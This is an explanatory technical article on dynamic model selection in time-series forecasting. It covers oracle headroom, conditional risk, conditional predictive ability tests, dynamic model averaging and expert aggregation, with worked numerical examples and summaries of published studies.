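# Dynamic Model Selection in Time-Series Forecasting: Choosing a Model for Each Input Window

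## What is chosen, and how often

Time-series forecasting is the prediction of future values of a quantity, such as electricity demand or shop sales, from its past values. Forecasting models include statistical formulas with a few parameters, neural networks and decision trees trained on the data at hand, and, most recently, large pretrained models that can forecast series absent from their training data. No model is the most accurate on every series, or even on every stretch of one series. Forecasters usually test several models on past data, then use the one with the lowest average error from then on. In dynamic model selection, a selector (a rule or a small trained model) instead chooses a model for each forecast based on the most recent values. This helps only if those values help predict which model is about to do well.

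The general problem is older than its use in forecasting. In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice asked how to pick, from several algorithms that solve the same kind of problem, the right one for a particular problem. *Algorithm Selection*, a page by the research group COSEAL, defines the task as finding a mapping from problem instances to algorithms that gives the best expected performance over the instances likely to occur. The idea reached forecasting through classification. *Online Explainable Forecasting using Regions of Competence* (Saadallah and Jakobs, 2024) describes how Ortega, Koppel and Argamon trained "referees" in 2001 to arbitrate among competing classifiers, and how Cerqueira and colleagues built a similar arrangement for time series in 2017. Rooney and colleagues adapted a method for choosing classifiers to models that predict a number instead of a class. *Evaluating Competence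 Measures for Dynamic Regressor Selection* (Moura, Cavalcanti and Oliveira, 2019) reports that many measures of a classifier's competence do not work for numerical predictions, so most methods judge a model by its errors on similar past cases.

### Windows, losses and candidates

To train or test a model, a forecaster cuts the series into windows. Each window consists of *w* consecutive values, which the model receives as input, and the next *H* values, which it has to predict. *H* is the horizon. Each window starts one step after the previous one. An hourly series of 1,000 values, cut with two days of input (*w* = 48) and one day to predict (*H* = 24), yields 929 windows. Neighbouring windows share nearly all their values, so together they provide far less evidence than the same number of non-overlapping windows would.

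Benchmarks therefore tend to use fewer windows. In *fev-bench*, a collection of 100 forecasting tasks, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) use up to 20 windows for datasets with fewer than ten series, up to 10 for those with ten to 2,000, and one for larger datasets. They give the model all the data before the cutoff instead of a fixed number of values, and they set horizons by what a user would need, such as 168 hours for energy demand or 30 days for retail sales.

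A loss is a number for how bad a forecast was on one window. The best model for a window is defined only once the loss is fixed, because different losses can rank the same models differently. Suppose that over two future steps one model misses by 2 and 2, and another by 0 and 3.5. The second has the lower mean absolute error (1.75 against 2), but the first has the lower mean squared error (4 against 6.1) because squaring gives large misses more weight.

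Errors in kilowatts and errors in loaves of bread cannot go into one average, and for that Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. It divides the forecast's mean absolute error by the error that a naive forecast made on the past of the same series:

MASE = (mean of |yₜ − ŷₜ| over the *H* future steps) ÷ (mean of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over the past steps)

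Here yₜ is the actual value, ŷₜ the forecast, and *m* the length of the season. With *m* = 1, as in the original version, the naive forecast repeats the last value. With *m* = 7 on daily data, it repeats the value from a week earlier. For a history of 10, 12, 11, 15, 14 and *m* = 1, the absolute changes between consecutive values are 2, 1, 4 and 1, which average 2. If the model predicts 14 and 14 and the outcomes are 16 and 13, its mean absolute error is 1.5 and its MASE is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

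A forecast can have a MASE above 1 and still beat the naive method. The denominator measures the error of naive forecasts one season ahead, while the numerator may cover forecasts much further ahead, where every method does worse. Some evaluations therefore divide the MASE by that of a naive forecast over the same period. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) computes the MASE of each window from that window's own history, adds up these values across a dataset, and divides the sum by the same sum for a seasonal naive forecast. A result below 1 then means an improvement on the naive method.

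Scaling errors affects averages across windows, but it cannot change which model wins on a single window of a single series, because it divides every candidate's error there by the same number. A window that follows a stretch with little variation has a small denominator, so it counts for more in the average. After a nearly flat stretch, the scaled error can become very large. *TimeRouter* (Ning, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a system that chooses among pretrained models, drops nearly constant series from its training data.

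The last component is the candidate pool, the set of models the selector chooses from. The pool can contain different kinds of models. *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (2026), a study of forecasting for patients in intensive care, has 14 candidates for each database of patient records. They include boosted decision trees, which learn from the training patients, two pretrained models used without further training, and ARIMA, a classical statistical model that the study fits afresh to every window (where the fit fails, it extends the last value along a straight line). TimeRouter's pool is more uniform, with four pretrained models, all frozen. In *Time-Series Classification for Dynamic Strategies in Multi-Step Forecasting* (2024), by Green, Stevens and colleagues, the candidates are all the same kind of network but produce a multi-step forecast in different ways.

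### Four units of choice

Consider a chain of bakeries that forecasts its sales for the coming week. It can choose a model at four levels.

Selection is coarsest when one model serves the whole task. A retail chain, for example, tests its models once and uses the best one to forecast every product in every shop. Selection at this level can be automatic, as in ZooCast, which matches models to tasks and is one of the systems that Ning and colleagues compare with their own.

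The next level is to choose a model for each series. The chain might use a model with a strong yearly pattern for Easter buns and a plain moving average for white bread, and never change either choice. *The Complexity Router* (2026) works at this level, sending each series either to a large pretrained model or to a specialist model that needs less computation. However, it tests each series on only one window, so choosing per series and choosing per window are the same in its experiments. The intensive-care study comes close to choosing per series, because it combines models separately for each variable.

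At the third level, the system chooses a model for each input window. It forecasts white bread with the moving average in an ordinary week, but uses a model that follows the last two days in the week after roadworks close the street. Next month it may return to the moving average. This is dynamic selection in the narrow sense, and both TimeRouter and the method of Green and colleagues work this way.

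The smallest unit for which a model can be chosen is a single future time step. When forecasting a week of white bread sales, the chain could use the fast-reacting model for Monday and Tuesday and the moving average for the rest. *Synapse* (Das, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the influence of six pretrained models at every step of the horizon. To see whether this could help, Das and colleagues used the actual outcomes to find the closest model at each step, then counted how often it changed. It changed on 51 to 58% of the steps in transport data, depending on the length of the horizon, but on only 14% in economic and financial data. They take the frequent switching as a strong justification for adapting at every step. The switching does show that a fixed choice loses accuracy in hindsight, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the switches, because if the closest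 of six evenly matched models were random at every step, it would still change on five steps out of six.

### Picking one candidate or weighting several

At any of these levels, the selector can return one model or a set of weights. With weights, the forecast is a weighted sum of the candidates' forecasts, and the weights depend on the window. Picking one model is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Green and colleagues point out that selection then becomes ordinary classification, with the name of the best candidate as the class to predict. Moura and colleagues also list an intermediate option, which discards the candidates that did worst on similar cases and weights the rest. TimeRouter picks one model when its selector's confidence is high and otherwise uses a weighted average of the whole pool.

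Averaging the candidates' forecasts can beat the best candidate on a window, whereas picking one can at most match it. For example, if one model forecasts 10 too high and another 10 too low, their average is exactly right. Averaging is also safer, because with absolute or squared error, the loss of a plain average never exceeds the average of the candidates' losses.

Moura and colleagues tested model selection on ordinary regression data, not time series. They trained 100 decision trees, each on a different random resample of the data, and for each test case picked the tree with the smallest distance-weighted squared error on the ten most similar training cases. This did worse than the plain average of the 100 trees on all 15 datasets, with an error 77% higher on the housing data. Using the same local errors to weight all the trees beat the plain average on 7 of the 15. Resampled trees are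 noisy near-copies of one another, which is about the worst case for picking and the best for averaging. Picking should work better with a pool of forecasting models that really differ.

### Reference points in a worked example

The table gives the losses of two models, A and B, on five windows, and lower is better. The last two columns are for a hypothetical selector that picks the better model on every window except 3 and 5.

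| Window | Loss of A | Loss of B | Lower of the two | Selector's pick | Selector's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 (A) | A | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 (B) | B | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 (A) | B | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 (B) | B | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 (A) | B | 4 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 | | 2.2 |

The best fixed model is the candidate with the lowest average loss over the test windows. Here that is B, with an average of 2.6. A has the lowest loss on three of the five windows, but only by small margins, and it trails by large margins on the other two, especially window 4.

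A practitioner can't know in advance that B will be the best fixed model, but can use the validation-chosen model, the candidate with the lowest average loss on earlier data. If that model is A, the practitioner's loss is 3.0. The selector's loss of 2.2 is then 0.8 lower than the practitioner's, but only 0.4 lower than B's. A paper that reports a gain over "the best single model" may mean either comparison. Green and colleagues compare their method with the best fixed model, which is the harder test.

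The hindsight oracle is an imaginary selector that sees the outcomes and takes the better model every time. Its mean is 1.8. The distance between the best fixed model and the oracle, 2.6 − 1.8 = 0.8, is the headroom, and a selector's result makes most sense as a share of it:

share of headroom recovered = (best fixed − selector) ÷ (best fixed − oracle) = (2.6 − 2.2) ÷ (2.6 − 1.8) = 0.5

Some papers report losses relative to the oracle instead. Green and colleagues divide every error by the error of the optimal dynamic choice, so a score of 1 is perfect. On that scale, B scores 1.44 and the selector scores 1.22, so the share recovered is still one half.

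Oracles often perform far better than real selectors. On data from the M4 forecasting competition, *The Complexity Router*'s rule for sending series to the pretrained model reached a MASE of 1.179, against 1.059 for an oracle that ranked the series by the pretrained model's true advantage. When the oracle had to send the same number of series as the rule, it still reached 1.072. Nearly all of the gap therefore came from sending the wrong series rather than the wrong number of them. Outside forecasting, *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model* (2026) tested selectors on predicting which students would drop out of online courses. In its main setup, the best single model was right 76.2% of the time and the oracle 82.5%. The selectors recovered none of that 6.3-point difference. Headroom is an upper limit on what selection can gain, and it usually overstates the achievable gain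 because part of the oracle's advantage is luck that no selector could predict.

The headroom also depends on the unit of choice, such as a window or a whole series. Suppose that windows 1 and 2 in the table come from one series and windows 3 to 5 from another. A and B tie on the first series with a total loss of 5 each, and B has the lower total on the second, 8 against 10. An oracle that must keep one model per series therefore has a total loss of 13, or a mean of 2.6, the same as B alone. The headroom is zero per series, compared with 0.8 per window. A finer unit or a larger pool can lower the oracle's loss but never raise it, so headroom figures from different papers are comparable only if both the unit and the pool match.

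Top-1 accuracy is the share of windows on which the selector chose the best candidate. The selector in the table scores 60%. The rule "always A" also scores 60%, but it does worse than the best fixed model and so recovers none of the headroom. A selector that errs only on window 4 scores 80% and has a mean loss of 2.6, no better than always using B. One that errs only on window 1 also scores 80%, with a mean loss of 2.2, which the selector in the table matched at 60%. Mean loss depends on how much loss each mistake adds, which top-1 accuracy ignores. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), which predicts which language model will do best on future data, makes the same point about its own rate of correct picks, noting that choosing a model that nearly tied with the winner matters less than choosing one that performs far worse. Hyndman and Koehler left rankings and percentages of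 wins out of their comparison because neither shows the size of the errors.

The measure also depends on the size of the pool. Choosing at random between two models is right half the time. Green and colleagues had about a dozen candidates at a horizon of 20 steps. Across all their experiments, the most frequent winner was best on only about 12% of windows, while their selectors found the best candidate on 40 to 58%. That is a large improvement in picking winners, but measuring its effect on forecast accuracy requires the average loss.

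## How much of the best model's advantage can be known in advance

The gain from dynamic selection depends on how much of the best model's advantage is predictable and how much is luck. In some windows, the recent values indicate which model will forecast better, and a selector can learn to use them. In others, the best model wins by chance. For example, if a storm keeps shoppers at home, whichever model happened to forecast low sales will be the most accurate, even though last week's sales contained no sign of the drop.

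### Realised loss and conditional risk

Write x for everything the forecaster knows when making the forecast, and Lₖ for the loss that candidate *k* then turns out to have, its realised loss. The conditional risk is the average of Lₖ over all the futures that could follow the same x:

Rₖ(x) = E[Lₖ | x]

No selector can do better than to pick the candidate with the lowest conditional risk on every window. The average loss of this ideal selector lies between those of the oracle and the best fixed model:

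E[minₖ Lₖ] ≤ E[minₖ Rₖ(x)] ≤ minₖ E[Rₖ(x)]

Both inequalities hold because the minimum of a set never exceeds any member of the set. On each window, the oracle's loss is at most Lₖ for every *k*. Its expected loss over the futures that could follow x is therefore at most Rₖ(x) for every *k*, and so at most the smallest of these risks. Averaging over x gives the left-hand inequality. The right-hand inequality holds because the smallest risk at x is at most the risk at x of any model fixed beforehand, and averaging over x preserves this.

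The right-hand gap is the reachable gap, the most that a selector could gain over the best fixed model. The left-hand gap is luck. Suppose a bakery's model A has a risk of 2 in ordinary weeks and 5 after a disruption, model B has a risk of 3 in both, and the two kinds of week are equally common. A averages 3.5 and B averages 3, while the ideal selector, which uses A in ordinary weeks and B after a disruption, averages 2.5. If the oracle averages 1.5, the headroom is 1.5, but only 0.5 of it is reachable. The split also depends on what x contains. If the bakery starts to record the council's roadworks notices, some of what was luck becomes predictable, although the models and their losses stay the same.

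With squared error the conditional risk takes a simple form, which Liang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Forecast*, use to analyse when extra candidate forecasts help:

Rₖ(x) = v(x) + (fₖ − μ(x))²

Here fₖ is the candidate's forecast, μ(x) is the average outcome given x, and v(x) is the variance around that average. The variance is the same for every candidate, so the ideal selector picks the forecast closest to μ(x). If one candidate always equals μ(x), it is the right choice on every window and the reachable gap is zero. Selection helps only when every candidate differs from μ(x) on some windows, and those windows are not the same for all candidates.

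Noise also makes the better candidate hard to recognise from outcomes. Suppose A always forecasts 1 below μ(x), B always forecasts 2 above it, and the outcome is normally distributed around μ(x) with a standard deviation of 5. A's risk is 26 and B's is 29, so the ideal selector always picks A. B's forecast is still closer whenever the outcome is more than 0.5 above μ(x), which happens on 46% of windows, so the ideal selector's top-1 accuracy would be only 54%.

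### What estimation costs

A real selector has only estimates of the risks. Let ε(x) be the largest error among these estimates on a given window. Suppose the selector picks candidate *a*, which has the lowest estimated risk, while candidate *b* has the lowest true risk. Then, with R̂ for an estimate,

R(a) ≤ R̂(a) + ε ≤ R̂(b) + ε ≤ R(b) + 2ε

The middle step holds because *a* has the lowest estimate, and the other two because no estimate is off by more than ε. Averaged over all windows, choosing by estimates adds at most 2E[ε(x)] to the loss, twice the expected largest estimation error. Selection helps only when the reachable gap exceeds the loss actually added by the selector's mistakes, and a gap larger than 2E[ε(x)] guarantees this. The guarantee is conservative. In the bakery example, it requires an expected error below 0.25, although every choice would be correct with any error below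 0.5.

When the estimates are averages of past losses, Liang and colleagues derive a bound on ε with two parts, sampling error and drift. For losses between 0 and 1 and 100 past windows that do not overlap, the sampling part is at most 0.15 for two candidates and 0.20 for eighty, with 95% probability. Drift is the difference between a candidate's average risk on those past windows and its risk now. Using only the latest 20 windows may reduce the drift, but it raises the sampling bound for two candidates to 0.33. These are worst-case figures. Typical errors are smaller, but they can still easily mask a reachable gap of a few hundredths.

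### Three worked examples

Suppose an outcome is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and one model always forecasts +1 while another always forecasts −1. An oracle that picks the correct model every time has a squared error of 0. A selector that must choose before seeing the outcome has an error of 0 half the time and 2² = 4 the other half, which averages 2, the same as either model alone. The oracle's advantage over the two models is therefore entirely luck. The plain average of the two forecasts is 0, which always misses by 1 and so has a squared error of 1. Liang and colleagues show that, in general, the expected squared error of a weighted average of forecasts equals the weighted average of their individual expected squared errors minus the spread of the forecasts around their combination, which here gives 2 − 1 = 1.

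Luck accounts for a larger share of the oracle's advantage as the pool grows. Suppose *K* candidates have independent errors, each uniform between 0 and 1, and x carries no information about them. The chance that all *K* errors exceed *t* is (1 − *t*)ᴷ, and the area under this curve from 0 to 1 is the expected minimum, 1/(*K* + 1). With four candidates, the oracle's average error is 0.2, against 0.5 for any fixed choice. The headroom is therefore 60% with four candidates and 80% with nine, even though a selector can learn nothing useful from x.

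Models that learn from the same data tend to make large errors on the same windows, which shrinks this effect. Suppose all four candidates have the same error on a share ρ of the windows and independent errors on the rest. The correlation between any two candidates' errors is then ρ, and the expected minimum error is 0.5ρ + 0.2(1 − ρ). The headroom falls from 60% when errors are independent to 30% at a correlation of 0.5 and 6% at 0.9.

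Even when the difference between windows is real and lasting, a selector may not be accurate enough to benefit from it. Suppose A is better on 70% of windows and B on 30%, always by one unit of loss. Always using A loses 0.3 units per window compared with the oracle. A selector that is right with probability *p* on both kinds of window loses 1 − *p*, so it beats A only if *p* is above 0.7. At 65% it is much better than chance but still worse than always using A. When it picks B, A is better on 56% of those windows, because A's windows are so much more common. At 80% it closes a third of the gap to the oracle. The required accuracy is lower if B's wins are larger. If B wins by two units where A wins by one, always using A is still the best fixed choice, but a selector needs to be right only about 54% of the time to beat it.

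### Testing whether the winner is predictable

Older tests of forecast accuracy compare the average losses of two methods. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, proposed a test for a forecaster who wants to know which will be more accurate at a particular future date. Let ΔL be the loss of forecast *f* minus the loss of forecast *g*. The null hypothesis is that the expected value of ΔL, given everything known when the forecasts are made, is zero at every date, so the forecaster cannot tell which forecast will do better.

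The working paper of the same title, Giacomini and White (2003), gives the procedure. The forecaster first chooses a few variables hₜ whose values are known at time *t*. A common choice is a constant and the latest loss difference, and an indicator of recessions is another candidate. Multiplying each variable by the loss difference that follows gives the products Zₜ₊₁ = hₜΔLₜ₊₁. Under the null hypothesis these average out to zero, apart from sampling noise. The test statistic measures how far they are from doing so:

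T = n Z̄′ Ω̂⁻¹ Z̄

Here *n* is the number of forecasts, Z̄ is the vector of average products, and Ω̂ is an estimate of their covariance matrix. With two variables, the test rejects at the 5% level when T exceeds 5.99, the critical value of a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. If the forecaster leaves out the variable that predicts the loss difference, the test may fail to detect that the difference is predictable, and every irrelevant variable reduces the test's power.

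Ω̂ needs a correction when forecasts are made several steps ahead. Two 24-hour forecasts made an hour apart share 23 hours, so one unexpectedly cold night affects both losses. For forecasts τ steps ahead, the null hypothesis implies only that products at least τ steps apart are uncorrelated. Giacomini and White therefore add to Ω̂ the estimated covariances between products up to τ − 1 steps apart, so that the effects of one cold night on several losses aren't treated as independent evidence.

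If the test rejects, the forecaster can use the same variables to choose the next model. The forecaster regresses past values of ΔL on hₜ, plugs in today's values to predict the next difference, and uses *g* if the prediction is above a threshold and *f* if it is below. Suppose the fitted equation is ΔL = 0.1 + 0.4 × (latest difference) and the threshold is zero. If the latest difference is −1, the prediction is −0.3 and the forecaster uses *f*. If the latest difference is 0.5, the prediction is 0.3 and the forecaster uses *g*.

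The test can reject even when switching would not improve the forecasts, because a method that is better all the time also has a predictable advantage, which the constant among the test's variables captures. Giacomini and White compared five ways of forecasting eight US economic series from a set of 146 monthly series. For industrial production one month ahead, they compared an autoregression, which uses only the series' own past, with a regression on all the variables that shrinks their coefficients towards zero. The shrinkage method had the lower predicted loss at every date from 1972 to 1998, so the rule would never have switched. The useful figure for dynamic selection is the share of dates on which the rule picks each method, which Giacomini and White report beside each test result.

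Later work questioned the null hypothesis itself. With squared error, the loss difference factors into (g − f)(2y − f − g), where *y* is the outcome. If the forecasts differ, the expected loss difference is zero only when the expected outcome lies exactly halfway between them. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, prove that the hypothesis fails whenever both forecasts use a fixed number of recent observations and the expected outcome also depends on older ones. McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, constructs a case in which the hypothesis holds, but calls it strange and very unlikely to occur in economic data. He illustrates this with three banks' inflation forecasts. For the hypothesis to hold for Morgan Stanley and J.P. Morgan, expected inflation would have to be the average of their forecasts every month.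 It could not also be the average of Morgan Stanley's and Goldman Sachs's forecasts unless J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs always made the same forecast.

We therefore learn little from a rejection, since the null hypothesis was almost certainly false to begin with. A failure to reject is not much more informative, because in most of McCracken's simulations with 25 to 175 forecasts, the test rejected a false null hypothesis less than a quarter of the time. At long horizons and with few forecasts, it also rejected a true null hypothesis in up to 40% of cases, against a nominal rate of 5%.

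Testing only whether a selector beats a fixed model on average is simpler, but correlated losses can still distort the test. Zhu and Timmermann recommend dividing the test period into a few blocks and applying an ordinary t-test to the block averages. They simulated 100 forecasts of a series with very skewed noise, using a model fitted to the last three values. The Giacomini-White statistic rejected a true hypothesis of equal average accuracy 53% of the time, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. With a standard correction for correlation, the rejection rate was 46%. The t-test on two blocks rejected the hypothesis 12% of the time.

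### When switching pays

A test result can also depend on where the test period begins. Smetanina (2018), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests*, gives an example where moving the date that splits the data can make the test favor either model, or neither. When relative performance changes over time, the model that did better in the past may not be the better choice for the next forecast.

*Conditional Rotation Between Forecasting Models* (Zhu and Timmermann, 2021) examines how much a forecaster gains in practice from the Giacomini-White switching rule, when everything has to be estimated from limited data. In one set of simulations, a small model always forecasts zero and a big model uses one predictor. The models are fitted to 100 observations and the rule to another 100, and the test covers 200. The gains were largest when the predictor was moderately useful and the variable that guided the switching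 was informative. Such a variable could lower the error of switching, relative to that of the small model, by about 10%. Switching gained little when the predictor was very strong, because the big model nearly always won, or very weak, because the two forecasts barely differed. When the predictor was strong and the guiding variable weak, switching did 1 to 2% worse than always using the big model.

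The variable that guides the choice between models need not help to forecast the outcome itself. Ignoring estimation error, the big model's advantage on one occasion is β²x² + 2βxε, where x is now the big model's predictor, β is the predictor's effect, and ε is the part of the outcome that neither model forecasts. A variable can be unrelated to ε but related to xε, in which case the predictor's effect is stronger at some times than at others. Zhu and Timmermann acknowledge that building this variation into the big model might work better than switching. But a forecaster who chooses between other people's forecasts often cannot see what went into them.

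Their results on real data are mixed. Switching between survey and Federal Reserve forecasts of US inflation gave a significantly lower error than the less accurate source, and matched or improved on the more accurate one. For US stock returns, which are much harder to predict, switching did slightly worse than always forecasting the historical average.

### Eighty candidates from one model

A single pretrained model can supply many different forecasts, which makes it easy to produce a large pool. Liang and colleagues generated 80 candidates per window from one frozen model. One candidate was the model's ordinary forecast. Others came from altering the input (for example, by smoothing or shifting it), using small networks to adjust the input or the forecast, or placing a similar stretch of the past before the input. They did this for six pretrained models on six datasets, with four horizons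 and three random seeds, and compared several ways of turning the candidates into one forecast. The table gives squared errors relative to the ordinary forecast.

| Method | What varies between windows | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecast | Nothing | 1.000 |
| Candidate with the lowest validation error | Nothing | 0.974 |
| Plain average of all 80 | Nothing | 0.965 |
| Learned weights | Nothing | 0.936 |
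| Ensemble built one candidate at a time | Nothing | 0.919 |
| Weights from errors on the preceding stretch | The weights | 0.970 |
| Weights from predicted errors | The weights | 0.961 |
| Ranker trained on pairs of candidates | The candidate | 0.983 |
| Classifier trained to name the winner | The candidate | 1.228 |
| Hindsight oracle | The candidate | 0.739 |

The oracle's error is 24% lower than the validation-chosen candidate's. The ensemble closes about 23% of that gap while using the same weights on every window. Both methods that pick a candidate for each window did worse than keeping the validation-chosen one throughout, and the classifier did much worse than the ordinary forecast. Adjusting the weights to each window gave results within half a percentage point of the plain average. All the clear gains in this experiment therefore came from averaging, and predicting which candidate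 would suit each window added almost nothing.

Liang and colleagues describe the remaining gap to the oracle as a promising direction for better selectors, but caution that the oracle does not measure achievable performance. They note that the oracle's error kept falling as the pool grew from one candidate to 80. The same decline occurs in the example with uniform errors, where there is nothing to learn, so the decline alone is not evidence that better selectors would help. Their selectors were small, and stronger ones may close some of the gap, but the experiment does not show how much of it can be closed.

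### Comparing the oracle with a null

One way to judge an oracle is to compute what it would score on candidates that contain no information. Rahman, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Oracle Headroom Without Signal*, though for estimating a person's current heart rate from thermal video of the face rather than for forecasting. They used 6,816 ten-second windows from 96 recordings. Seven signals, each processed in 24 ways, gave 168 candidate estimates per window.

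The oracle's mean error was 0.91 beats per minute, against 10.74 for the best fixed candidate. This gap is weaker evidence than usually assumed that a good selector could remove most of the error, because an oracle can also reach a low error by choosing among random guesses. With 168 guesses between 45 and 180 beats per minute, its expected error would be about 0.40. The real candidates were partly copies of one another, and their oracle did about as well as one choosing among 73 independent random guesses. The best of twelve signal-quality measures, used as a selector, gave an error of 18.03. Always answering 74.6, the average heart rate, gave 8.61, which was lower than any fixed candidate.

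Rahman and colleagues then replaced the real signal with others that could not reveal the heart rate in that window, and processed them in the same 24 ways. The oracle's error was 11.34 with white noise, 6.92 with noise whose spectrum resembled slow thermal drift, and 4.62 with the forehead signal from a different recording, compared with 4.61 with the correct forehead signal. Practically all of the oracle's success with the correct signal therefore came from having 24 plausible numbers to choose from. However, the substitute recording usually came from the same person, so it may have preserved that person's typical heart rate. The test also covered only the sets of 24 candidates, not the full 168. Rahman and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports an oracle's error also report the number of candidates and the oracle's error on a substitute signal of this kind with the same number of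 candidates.

Forecasting needs a different null, because the candidates usually contain information about the outcome. To test whether x contains information about which candidate will be closest, a forecaster can pair each window's inputs with the candidates' losses from another window and retrain the selector. The oracle's score stays the same because it depends only on the losses. If the selector does as well on the shuffled pairs as on the real ones, it has learned only which candidate is best on average.

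## Choosing by errors on recent or similar windows

The simplest selectors estimate each candidate's conditional risk from past losses and pick the candidate with the lowest estimate. They need no trained classifier, only a rule for which past windows to use. Some rules use the most recent windows, on the assumption that a model that has just done well will continue to do well. Others use the windows most similar to the current one, regardless of their age.

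### Recent losses

The rolling rule averages each candidate's loss over the last *n* windows and picks the lowest average. Exponential forgetting replaces the sharp cutoff with weights that decline gradually. If Lₖ(t) is candidate *k*'s loss on window *t*, its discounted loss is

Dₖ(t) = Lₖ(t) + α Dₖ(t − 1)

and the rule picks the candidate with the lowest D for the next window. The forgetting factor α lies between 0 and 1. The weights add up to about 1/(1 − α), so α = 0.95 corresponds to a memory of roughly 20 windows.

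A rule that compares errors over fewer recent windows adapts faster when the better model changes, but noise makes it pick the worse model more often. In the earlier example of two forecasts with constant biases, A is always the right choice, but noise brings B closer to the outcome on 46% of windows, so a rule that uses only the last window picks B 46% of the time. This falls to 38% with ten windows and 16% with a hundred, provided that the windows do not overlap. But if the two models then swap roles permanently, the hundred-window rule typically takes about fifty windows to switch to B.

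Long horizons add a further delay. In macroeconomic forecasting, *From Many Models, One* (2025) bases the weights for a forecast *h* steps ahead only on forecasts made at least *h* steps earlier, because the outcomes of later ones are still unknown. Someone who forecasts a year ahead every month therefore judges the models by forecasts at least a year old.

### Dynamic model selection in econometrics

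Raftery, Kárný and Ettler, in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*, developed a probabilistic version of forgetting for a cold rolling mill, where sensors measure the output with a delay. Each model has a probability πₖ of being the right one at the moment. Before each forecast, the method flattens these probabilities slightly, and after each outcome it updates them:

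forget: πₖ⁻ = πₖ^α ÷ Σⱼ πⱼ^α

update: πₖ = πₖ⁻ pₖ(y) ÷ Σⱼ πⱼ⁻ pⱼ(y)

Here pₖ(y) is the probability density that model *k* had assigned to the outcome *y*. Dynamic model averaging weights the forecasts by πₖ⁻, while dynamic model selection uses only the model with the highest πₖ⁻. Suppose two models have probabilities 0.90 and 0.10, and α is 0.95. Forgetting changes them to 0.89 and 0.11. If the second model had assigned the outcome twice the density the first did, the update then changes them to 0.80 and 0.20. In an abstract for a talk on the method, Raftery reports that it quickly settled on the best model when there were only a few candidates and one was clearly better.

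Taking logarithms shows that this is exponential forgetting with −log pₖ(y) as the loss. *Dynamic Model Averaging for Practitioners in Economics and Finance* (2016), which describes a software package for the method, repeats the usual advice to keep α close to one. In *Forecasting Inflation Using Dynamic Model Averaging*, Koop and Korobilis (2011) calculate that, for quarterly data, performance five years ago counts about 80% as much as last quarter's when α = 0.99, and about 35% as much when α = 0.95.

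Such long memories make the rule slow to switch models. If A has beaten B by a constant margin for many years and B then starts to beat A by the same margin, the rule switches to B once α raised to the number of quarters since the reversal falls below one half. That takes 14 quarters at α = 0.95 and 69 quarters, or about 17 years, at 0.99. If B's new margin is five times A's old one, the switch takes only 4 quarters at 0.95 and 19 at 0.99. *Sophisticated and small versus simple and sizeable* (2017) reports such a lag in macroeconomic forecasts for three countries. Dynamic selection tended to improve the forecasts, but its persistent weights took time to adapt to a new regime.

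Koop and Korobilis forecast US inflation with 14 possible predictors, such as unemployment and housing starts. Including or excluding each one gives 16,384 models. The models' coefficients also change over time, and a second forgetting factor, λ, sets how fast. The table gives mean squared errors from 1970 to 2008 for one of the two inflation measures.

| Method | One quarter ahead | Eight quarters ahead |
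|---|---|---|
| Dynamic selection, α = λ = 0.95 | 13.80 | 22.09 |
| Dynamic selection, α = λ = 0.99 | 15.78 | 26.65 |
| Dynamic averaging, α = λ = 0.95 | 14.96 | 21.38 |
| Dynamic averaging, α = λ = 0.99 | 14.60 | 25.42 |
| Static averaging, α = λ = 1 | 15.60 | 29.99 |
| Static averaging, different prior and estimation | 14.35 | 23.98 |
| Random walk | 19.00 | 53.30 |

With fast forgetting, selection one quarter ahead had a 12% lower error than the static average with the same set-up, but only 4% lower than the other static average. With slow forgetting, it beat neither. The best setting at this horizon was α = 0.95 with λ = 0.99, which gave an error of 12.81, and Koop and Korobilis conclude that letting the model change mattered more than letting its coefficients change. However, they compared these settings on the test period, and a forecaster in 1970 could not have known which would do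 best. The changes in the best model were long-lasting. The three-month Treasury bill rate predicted well in the 1970s but dropped out around 1980, and households' inflation expectations became the dominant predictor after the mid-1980s.

Bork and Møller (2014), in *Forecasting house prices in the 50 states using Dynamic Model Averaging*, applied the method to quarterly house-price growth. Ten predictors gave 1,024 models per state, and the method chose α each quarter from five values between 0.95 and 0.99. Over 1995 to 2012, the average squared error relative to a forecast of the historical mean was 0.80 for dynamic selection, 0.90 for static selection and 0.75 for dynamic averaging. When Bork and Møller held α at 1 and let only the coefficients adapt, the error for averaging was 0.84, so changing the model weights contributed to the improvement.

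Picking one model was riskier than averaging. Dynamic selection had the lowest relative error in any state, 0.50 in Nevada, but it failed to beat the historical mean in four states, and in Kentucky it was 17% worse. Averaging the 64 most probable models reduced the relative error to 0.97 in Kentucky and the national average to 0.75. A plain average of all 1,024 regressions, fitted to the latest 15 years, had a relative error of 0.79, about the same as dynamic selection. Adapting helped most in the states with the most volatile markets. Every method did badly around the turn of 2009, when prices in many states rose after a run of falls.

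### Expert aggregation

Dynamic model selection needs a probability density from every model. Expert aggregation, a branch of online learning, needs only losses. Its basic rule, exponential weights, multiplies each candidate's weight by a factor that shrinks as its loss grows:

wₖ(t + 1) = wₖ(t) exp(−γLₖ(t)) ÷ Σⱼ wⱼ(t) exp(−γLⱼ(t))

The learning rate γ controls how strongly one loss affects the weights. The rule's regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed candidate in hindsight. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) states that over *T* windows and *K* candidates, this regret grows at most in proportion to √(T log K). For losses between 0 and 1 and a well-chosen γ, the standard bound is √(T ln K / 2). With ten candidates and 1,000 windows, this is about 34, or 0.034 per window.

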